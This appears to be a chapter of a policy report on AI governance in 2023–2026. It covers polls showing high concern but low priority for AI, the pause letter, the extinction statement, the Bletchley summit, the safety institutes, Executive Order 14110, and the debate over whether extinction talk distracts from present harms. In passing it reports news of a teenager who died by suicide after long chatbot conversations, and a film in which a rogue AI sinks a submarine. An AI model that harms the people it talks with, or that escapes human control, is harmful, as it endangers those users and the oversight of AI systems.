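| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 70 are concerned about AI. But when a pollster asks all 100 to name the single most important problem, 70 say the cost of living, 29 say health care and one says AI. The headlines "70 per cent concerned about AI" and "1 per cent call AI the top problem" would both be accurate.

Suppose that something frightening happens and everyone's worry about AI rises by two points. The number who are concerned stays at 70, because the 30 least worried voters only reach 4. But the 29 who had put health care first now put AI first. The share who call AI the top problem therefore rises from 1 to 30 per cent, a change that a politician who watched only the concern figure would miss.

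### American polls in 2023

Elsey and Moss (2023) polled Americans online in April 2023 and analysed 2,444 responses in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They told people that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and that others disagreed. Support for a pause was 51 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed. Asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines, 70 per cent said yes and 21 per cent said no.

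Of the same people, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about the effects of AI in their daily lives. When they had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI, fewer than chose asteroids.

Elsey and Moss ran another poll for their employer, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. They sampled 2,503 adults and kept 2,407 after checks on attention and consent. Of these, 59 per cent agreed with the statement, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. But 68 per cent worried about AI "only a little bit" or not at all. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support any particular policy.

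Some pollsters did ask about a particular policy. In July the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 adults whether Congress should make the companies' voluntary White House commitments legally binding. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that a research group updated through 2023, 71 per cent said yes and 16 per cent said no. Congress did not pass such a requirement, though few proposals in American politics are that popular.

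Morning Consult polled 2,203 adults in the last days of October, just before President Biden signed his executive order. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported that 69 per cent were concerned about the development of AI, but regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities. The top four were preventing a government shutdown, cutting the deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy. Axios concluded that Congress might leave AI regulation until after the 2024 election.

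Gallup (2023) asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This question is the hardest test of public concern about AI because it offers no list to choose from.

| What the pollster asked in 2023 | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Are you concerned about the development of AI? (Morning Consult) | 69% |
| Is regulating AI a top priority? (Morning Consult, one of 15 items) | 27% |
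| What is the country's most important problem? (Gallup, own words) | Under 1% said AI |

Gallup lets people name more than one problem, so they could mention AI without leaving out inflation. Between 29 and 38 per cent named an economic problem in each month of 2023. Gallup's nearest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1 per cent in the seven monthly polls that Gallup (2024) published up to June 2024.

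AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed 28 surveys from that year and consistently found a lot of concern about AI and a lot of support for regulation among both Democrats and Republicans, but AI ranked low against other issues. The risks that came most readily to people's minds were misinformation, automation and loss of privacy, while loss of control and bias came up less.

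### How wording changed the answers on extinction

Polls on extinction gave such different results in 2023 that a politician could have found one to support almost any position. In March the polling company Public First (2023) asked 2,052 American adults how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1 per cent. In June Rethink Priorities asked for the chance of extinction by 2100, a shorter period, and the median was 15 per cent.

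Much of the gap probably comes from the answer formats. Public First offered six options, and 1 per cent was the third-lowest, so someone with no firm view who picked a middle option would have chosen something close to it. Rethink Priorities asked people to name a percentage. The most common answer was again about 1 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 26 per cent. AI Impacts argued that people's real estimate must be far below 15 per cent, because they rated several other dangers as more serious.

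Answers to questions about concern are hard to interpret. In an April YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss pointed out that a person might say this because extinction seemed likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because the thought made them anxious. Even a question about whether AI would do more good than harm produced very different results. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9 per cent expected more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss described AI differently, offered more answer options, and found 48 per cent.

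AI ranked near the bottom whether people chose from a list of policies, compared threats to humanity or answered in their own words.

In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample to explain their views on the extinction statement. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent wrote that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. About 22 per cent said AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and another said Siri could not take dictation properly. Many seemed to think that nobody needed to deal with AI now if it could not cause extinction today. An elected official who sincerely reasoned the same way would put off legislation.

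### Britain and countries outside the West

British opinion seems to have been similar. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found that people in Britain and the United States might be more concerned than optimistic, though results varied and many people felt both. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, lists a Public First poll in which British respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at 9 per cent (*Polls and surveys*). That figure deserves little weight, given how much the American figures changed with the wording.

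The best evidence of how AI ranked among other issues in Britain is from June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI had been in the news constantly for two and a half years by then, so it is unlikely to have ranked much higher in 2023.

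Outside the West the evidence is thinner and mostly indirect. From March to October 2025 Gallup asked people in 107 countries about the top issue facing their nation. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reported that 57 per cent in Ireland named the economy or affordability, and that Nigeria, Zambia and Egypt had similar figures. About a third of South Koreans named politics and government, as did a higher share in Taiwan, which faces the threat of a Chinese invasion. These figures do not measure opinion on AI, but they suggest that few people considered it their country's top issue. In 2023, a Nigerian politician who wanted to be re-elected had more reason to talk about food prices than about AI.

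People in poorer countries may also have been less worried about AI. Gallup found in 2026 that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear AI more, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If so, AI stayed off the agenda in the United States because worried voters had other priorities, and in many poorer countries perhaps because voters were not especially worried.

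### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper described what tends to happen to issues that voters do not follow in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in several European countries and Japan. Hardly any voters cared about these rules, and managers usually got the ones they wanted, whichever party was in power. His argument goes roughly like this:

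1. When few voters follow an issue, a politician gains little by studying it or taking a stand.
2. Politicians and journalists therefore rely on people who already understand it, who often work for the companies concerned.
3. Those companies and a small number of officials settle the rules, mostly out of public view.
4. If the issue becomes prominent, politicians have a reason to compete over it, and the companies lose much of their advantage.

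Trippenbach and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI and expect that, without public pressure, American policy will favour the industry. The reasoning fits much of what happened in 2023. Presidents and ministers can act without public demand, and they took most of the government action on frontier AI outside the EU that year. Lobbyists also had an easier time with members of Congress who had heard little about AI from their constituents.

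The EU is an obvious problem for this view. French, German and Polish voters also ranked AI low, and they probably ranked it no higher in 2021, when the Commission published its draft law. Yet the EU passed the strictest general AI law in the world. South Korea also passed a general AI law, though its voters seem to have had other priorities too.

Culpepper's theory can accommodate this, because he gave officials a larger role on issues that require formal legislation and did not claim that companies win every contest voters ignore. On this reading, when voters pay little attention, decisions fall to whoever holds the formal powers and takes an interest, which meant the Commission in Brussels and committee leaders in Washington.

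The theory explains only why voters did not force Congress to overcome its usual obstacles. It is consistent with both the AI Act and the lack of an American law, so it does not explain the difference between them.

Another objection is that AI was not a quiet issue in 2023. Culpepper measured an issue's prominence by its newspaper coverage, and by that measure AI was one of the most prominent of the year. It also filled a Senate hearing room with cameras, which hostile takeovers never did. Perhaps AI was an in-between case that voters often heard about but did not vote on.

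Gallup's open question may also be too strict a test of whether an issue matters politically. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 per cent of Americans named the environment, 1 per cent named abortion and fewer named guns. Yet American politicians don't think it safe to ignore abortion or guns, because both have organised groups of voters who will support or oppose a candidate over that issue alone. AI had no comparable group in 2023, and this probably explains politicians' behaviour better than the 1 per cent figure does.

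### Who would get the credit

Even a politician who noticed the 70 per cent support for regulation had reason to doubt that it would win many votes. Americans wanted regulation, but in an Ipsos poll of June 2023, listed by AI Impacts, 72 per cent did not trust the federal government to regulate AI and 27 per cent did.

Voters have not agreed since then on who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 in which 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach. But 28 per cent thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. A senator who helped pass a federal law would therefore have been taking on a role that about three-quarters of voters wanted someone else, or nobody, to have.

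Neither party has an advantage on the issue. In October 2026, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on the subject.

The same figures can also be read as an opportunity for politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents to a 2026 survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "real potential rewards" for whichever party could convince people that it had the right approach (ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*).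 He may be right, but a party needs years to build such a reputation, and neither had started to do so in 2023.

### Opinion by 2026

Public concern about AI has grown since ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came by 2023, which means much of the public had already become more worried by then. Concern among adults under 30 has continued to rise since.

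Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. He used only polls that recruited people at random, and excluded polls that anyone can sign up for because they can give very inaccurate results. By that standard he would have excluded the two Rethink Priorities polls from 2023, which recruited people through an online survey site and adjusted the results to match the population.

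Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. He reads a little too much into the word "concerned", for the reasons Elsey and Moss gave in 2023.

A poll with a stricter question produced a much lower figure. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The 25 per cent in the headline are the voters who thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

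By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. The other 4 per cent or so who put AI in their top two did not expect extinction and were presumably worried about something else, such as their jobs. "Don't care" is a harsh description of the 25 per cent, because some may think that no politician can do anything about the risk, and others may not have thought about the question before the pollster asked it.

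In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, cited in the Los Angeles Times article, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Few people want to stop AI altogether, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but also thought the country needed to develop it faster than China did.

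Three years of news had made Americans more worried about AI, but when Gallup asked them an open question about the country's biggest problem in September 2026, the share who named computers and technology was still 1 per cent.

Voters' priorities could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before 2022, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expect concern about AI to rise. Their estimate for January 2028 in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* was about 12 per cent, roughly the share who named the high cost of living in September 2026. At that level, a candidate would need something to say about AI.

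### Which warnings raise AI's priority

Campaigners who want AI laws have started testing which arguments might move AI up voters' lists of priorities. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. People tend to call everything important in surveys, and forcing them to choose avoids this.

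Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction fared poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

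The test compared messages, so the last-place result for extinction warnings shows only that the other messages did better, not that these warnings have no effect. The study also did not require anyone to sign a petition or call a representative. But earlier evidence is consistent with the result. Elsey and Moss found in 2023 that worry about AI was more strongly associated with expecting general harm than with expecting extinction. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters asked whether economic disruption or loss of human control worries them more lean towards economic disruption.

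People who doubt the danger may need a different argument. Moss and Sleegers thought comparing AI with nuclear war might backfire, since many people objected to the comparison. They suggested explaining why preparation has to begin early, even if the danger is years away.

Talking about jobs may raise AI's priority among voters without creating demand for rules on frontier AI. Voters who are afraid of losing their jobs will probably ask for retraining, taxes on automation or limits on layoffs, none of which would make a company test whether its model could help someone build a bioweapon. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will create demand for broader safety rules, but their message test cannot show whether that would happen. Their focus groups gave some reason to doubt that voters would demand political action even on jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing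 work to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

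## What brought frontier AI to governments' attention

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models (quoted in Ritchie et al.). Seven months later, Rishi Sunak met with officials from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks that terrorists could use the most powerful of these models or that humans could lose control of them. That same week, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of very large future models to report to the US government.

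Almost nothing the four explanations rely on had changed in those seven months. Voters in both countries still ranked AI far below the cost of living. Congress and Parliament had nearly the same members, few of whom had followed the subject before, and companies were lobbying harder than ever. But well-known scientists and company leaders had begun to publicly warn of catastrophe, and a prime minister and a president were spending time on AI.

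### The pause letter

The first of these warnings came eight days after the release of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter initiated by Max Tegmark of MIT, called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public pause that outsiders could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. Work on existing systems could continue.

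Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter. So were leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that would have had to do most of the pausing, did not sign.

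No government imposed a moratorium. Musk, the most famous signatory, started an AI company of his own that year. The letter's other requests did better:

| What the letter wanted from governments | What Britain or the United States had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| A moratorium, if laboratories would not pause | Nothing |
| Capable regulators dedicated to AI | Safety institutes in both countries, without regulatory powers |
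| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | A US duty to report very large training runs |
| Ways to tell real material from synthetic | US plans for guidance on labels and watermarks |
| Auditing and certification | Testing by agreement with the companies |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | No new law |
| Public money for technical safety research | £100 million for a British taskforce |

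The overlap does not prove that officials were following the letter, since several of these ideas were already circulating. Direct evidence of a response is more limited. Damian Collins, a Conservative member of parliament, cited the letter in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. The clearest link is Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who signed the letter in the spring and was running the government's AI taskforce by the summer.

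### Hinton and the extinction statement

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. In 2012 he and his students had built AlexNet, an image-recognition system so much better than its rivals that it turned researchers around the world towards the methods behind today's AI. Ritchie and colleagues write that he left to speak freely about AI risks, while Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write that he mainly wanted to be free to criticise Google. Hinton said at the time that Google had behaved responsibly, which fits the first account better.

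Hinton probably mattered because he was difficult to dismiss. A sceptic can call an AI company head's warnings advertising, but Hinton had given up a senior job at Google and said he partly regretted his life's work. He had no list of demands, and it is hard to tie any particular government decision to his departure.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, which is surely one reason so many people could agree to it. An executive who would not accept a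 six-month pause could still agree that governments should give the risk of extinction priority.

According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about such risks, politicians took up existential risk in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in the Parliament in September.

However, the statement can explain British policy at most in part, because Sunak had discussed existential threats with three of its signatories six days before it came out.

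### Sunak's taskforce and summit

Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce initially treated AI's risks as secondary to developing and using the technology. When the government announced it in the spring, with £100 million in funding, the stated aims were to give Britain its own capabilities and to spread the use of "safe and reliable" models. Officials hoped it would help make the country a "science and technology superpower" by 2030.

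On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said in a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work with the taskforce and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

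In June Sunak announced the summit and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", though his government had no plans to regulate frontier AI. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge. Hogarth had warned against a reckless race to build human-level AI and written, "We are not powerless to slow down this race." The government later renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government needed no new law for any of this because it had already promised the money.

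The idea of a summit also predated 2023. The House of Lords committee that dismissed many fears about AI in 2018 had also proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. In 2023 the government used that proposal to discuss the danger the committee had played down, an example of what Kingdon describes as attaching an existing solution to a new problem.

Sunak also had reasons of his own. He had become prime minister only weeks before ChatGPT came out, had many connections in Silicon Valley, and wanted economic growth and an international role for Britain after Brexit. A summit on AI safety offered Britain such a role without putting growth at risk.

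Meanwhile, researchers were working out what governments might do about the most powerful models. Under "frontier AI regulation", a government would set rules for a handful of models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety, and leave most AI companies alone. The computing power needed for the most capable models grew about fourfold each year, so few companies could afford to build them. Critics objected that such rules would concentrate power in those few companies and that the dangers were speculative. Ritchie and colleagues say the idea was useful enough to catch on. They are probably right, though one of them, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of the paper that set it out.

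### Bletchley Park and the institute

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led the preparations for the summit. Sunak's team had to decide whether to invite China. Hawks in his party opposed this, but his team thought any agreement would mean far less without China. Nobody was sure that Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the declaration, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

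Governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing new models. An international panel was to write regular reports on the science, and Bengio took charge of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a recent example.

The summit also led companies to publish descriptions of their safety policies. TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023) reported that many fell short of the practices the British government had recommended beforehand. For example, no company let safety testers check its training data. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who told the public about threats to its way of life and then said he would not rush to act. Kyle became technology secretary the following July and did not introduce an AI bill either.

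At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its purpose was to test models and "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said he would once have expected such a body to go badly wrong, was impressed by how quickly it ran large tests on his company's model. His praise is good evidence that the institute was competent, but it still needed the companies' consent to test their models. As of April 2024, many had not given it access to their newest models before release.

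### Biden and the cloned voices

*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, gives the best account of how the American order came about. It relies heavily on Biden's staff, who had reason to make him look engaged, but it includes details that are harder to invent. His council of science advisers spent two meetings on AI and his cabinet another two. On 26 October he met his aides to review the final text, and the meeting, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70. That week he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and a new speaker of the House.

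Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Most of Biden's concerns were fairly ordinary. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. He worried that scammers would call older Americans and sound like their relatives, so he made labelling AI-generated material a priority. At Camp David, he and Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried before, the film gave him plenty to worry about.

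Boak and O'Brien do not mention the open letters, but they report that Biden thought the government had dealt with social media too late and that he told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, "We can't move at a normal government pace." He saw waiting as the mistake to avoid, whereas ministers in London warned against rushing to legislate.

Outside groups also pressed him, mainly about harms that people were already suffering. Labour and civil rights organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, met White House officials to make sure the policy covered discrimination and workers' rights. Warnings about extinction were therefore only one source of pressure, and the part of the order on frontier models reflects them most closely.

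### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October. It set tasks for many federal agencies, with deadlines ranging from 90 days to a year. The safety and security tasks were due first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write standards for testing AI systems before release, and the Commerce Department was to write guidance on watermarks.

Only a small part of the order placed a duty directly on AI developers. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run and share its safety test results. The threshold was ten times the one the EU chose that December, and no model at the time reached it.

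A president cannot normally order private companies to hand over test results, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The choice of law also shaped what companies were required to do. The government could fairly easily argue that it needed to know about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would have had much more difficulty arguing that the act let it license chatbots.

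Experts told TIME that the president had reached the limit of his powers and that stronger measures would need an act of Congress. The order could make a developer report a bad test result, but it could not use that result to block the model's release. It also could not make developers liable to the people their models harmed, or create a regulator with permanent powers.

The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 but could not give it much money. The institute got a budget of $10 million in March 2024, whereas Britain had started its taskforce with £100 million. When the administration asked for more, Congress cut NIST's funds instead.

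Agencies mostly kept to the timetable. According to the White House (2024), Reed convened a council of top officials three months after the signing to review what the agencies had finished.

### Why presidents and ministers moved first

Sunak and Biden could each summon the world's leading AI executives and scientists and learn enough in a few months to make a decision. Teaching a majority of the 535 members of Congress as much took years. In this respect, the speed of the two governments supports the view that lack of knowledge held legislatures back.

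Not all British legislators supported their government's approach. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and complained that it did not regulate AI development at all. He understood the issue but had no control over the government's plans for legislation.

Neither Sunak nor Biden needed voters to care about AI risk, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Both leaders also benefited from resources they already had. Sunak had a taskforce, its budget and an old proposal for a summit. Biden had the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

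Three chief executives helped persuade a prime minister that their products might be dangerous to humanity, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that company influence delayed regulation. In return they got a summit and an institute that tested models by agreement, which was probably about all they wanted. Companies can draw governments' attention to a risk and still prefer soft rules for it. The White House commitments in July had followed the same pattern.

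The two governments could also move quickly because they asked for so little. If Sunak had proposed licences for frontier models, he would have needed a bill, and some of the executives who came to Bletchley would have lobbied against it. He had a majority in the House of Commons, so he could have tried. He acted on everything except the law, which suggests that, at least by the autumn, he was choosing to wait to legislate.

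### What survived 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months. He could revoke an order with only his signature, but undoing a statute would have required Congress, which would probably have found repealing an AI law as difficult as passing one.

Other parts of the 2023 effort continued under new names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that standards would no longer limit innovators. It was renamed again in October 2026, and the new name includes "Super Intelligence".

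The summits continued, with less agreement. China did not sign the declaration at the second one, in Seoul in May 2024. China did sign at the third, in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, though they had been the main sponsors of international work on AI safety fifteen months earlier. The US vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety.

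The American centre's testing of new models began under Biden and continued under Trump. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the centre still evaluated models before release for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with the main developers. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that an order Trump signed in June 2026 allowed the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agreed. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's lead.

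This fits the last stage of Downs's cycle, in which new agencies outlast the public excitement. An institute has staff, equipment and working relationships that a new president may find useful, whereas the duty to report was only a paragraph in a document. However, companies can leave a voluntary agreement, so by late 2026 the surviving American arrangement was legally weaker than the one Trump had revoked, even if it involved more testing.

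### The charge of distraction

Many researchers thought the warnings of 2023 did harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and her co-authors answered the pause letter within days by calling for attention to the harms AI was already causing. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argued that such talk encouraged countries to race for powerful AI and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate it.

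An article in Scientific American called the promises AI companies made at the White House toothless and said that their talk of existential risk misdirected regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance, suspected that the extinction statement was an attempt to slow or divert the EU's AI Act. If so, it failed, because the European Parliament voted two weeks later for binding duties on developers of foundation models.

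Another objection comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that a focus on extinction reflects the fears of wealthy people in rich countries. False information had damaged politics in Kenya and elsewhere before large language models existed. The article cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though the committee refused to rule out catastrophe.

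Swoboda and colleagues put the charge in the form of an argument so that they could test it:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
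3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in other industries too, usually by playing risks down. Politicians kept working on present harms. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The second premise assumes that attention to one risk reduces attention to another, but worry about one risk of a technology might just as well spread to others. They concede that there are some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data.

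Their case is persuasive against the claim that warnings of extinction made governments stop addressing present harms altogether. It is less persuasive against the milder claim that governments would have done more about those harms without the warnings, because examples of politicians who took action on bias cannot show what they would have done otherwise. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

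### Searches, grants and headlines

Swoboda and colleagues rely for evidence on a December 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who complained that people on both sides had made confident claims about distraction without checking them. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk, examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, charitable funding, and the comparison with environmentalism.

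The search analysis covered 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. Interest in most of them was at least as high after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. But interest in AI generally was rising, so Grunewald built a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that overall rise. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most of the topics, the effect could have been zero. Grunewald acknowledged that the model surely left out other influences and called the result weak evidence.

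In August 2023, after the warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so a slower shift away from such work would not have shown up yet.

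In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments in 2024, they showed each of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or headlines on one of three subjects: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential threat headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which already worried participants more than catastrophe did.

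In one of the three experiments, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result had borderline statistical significance and did not recur in the larger experiment that followed, so it was probably noise.

But findings from individuals reading five headlines may not apply to governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open whether institutions shift their agendas, money and expertise. Ministers have limited time, and summits have a fixed number of sessions.

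At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk were about dangers linked to catastrophe, and one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald saw this as some evidence for the critics but thought it natural for an international meeting to discuss global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on litter. This is a reasonable defence of the summit, but it does not cover the institute that came out of it, which received most of Britain's new money for AI safety and had little to do with hiring software or credit scores.

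Biden's order covered a broader range of harms than Sunak's summit, perhaps because of who was consulted. Civil rights groups and trade unions, traditional allies of Biden's party, pressed him for months. Sunak had no such allies pushing him, and critics of his summit complained that it left out civil society. Extinction warnings seem to have drawn attention away from other harms where nobody with influence was raising them.

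### Who led the debate in Sweden

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who put AI risk on the agenda in Sweden. They found 318 opinion articles in Swedish newspapers that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. Most mentioned it only in passing, and 74 were mainly about it.

An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the articles among themselves. They classified an article as being about risk only if risk was part of its main argument. They defined short-term risks as concrete, current problems, such as unreliable facial recognition, and long-term risks as hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

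| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Academics wrote the most articles, and politicians never made long-term risk their main subject. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Articles on short-term risks increased most and those on long-term risks more modestly, which suggests that talk of extinction did not push present harms out of the newspapers.

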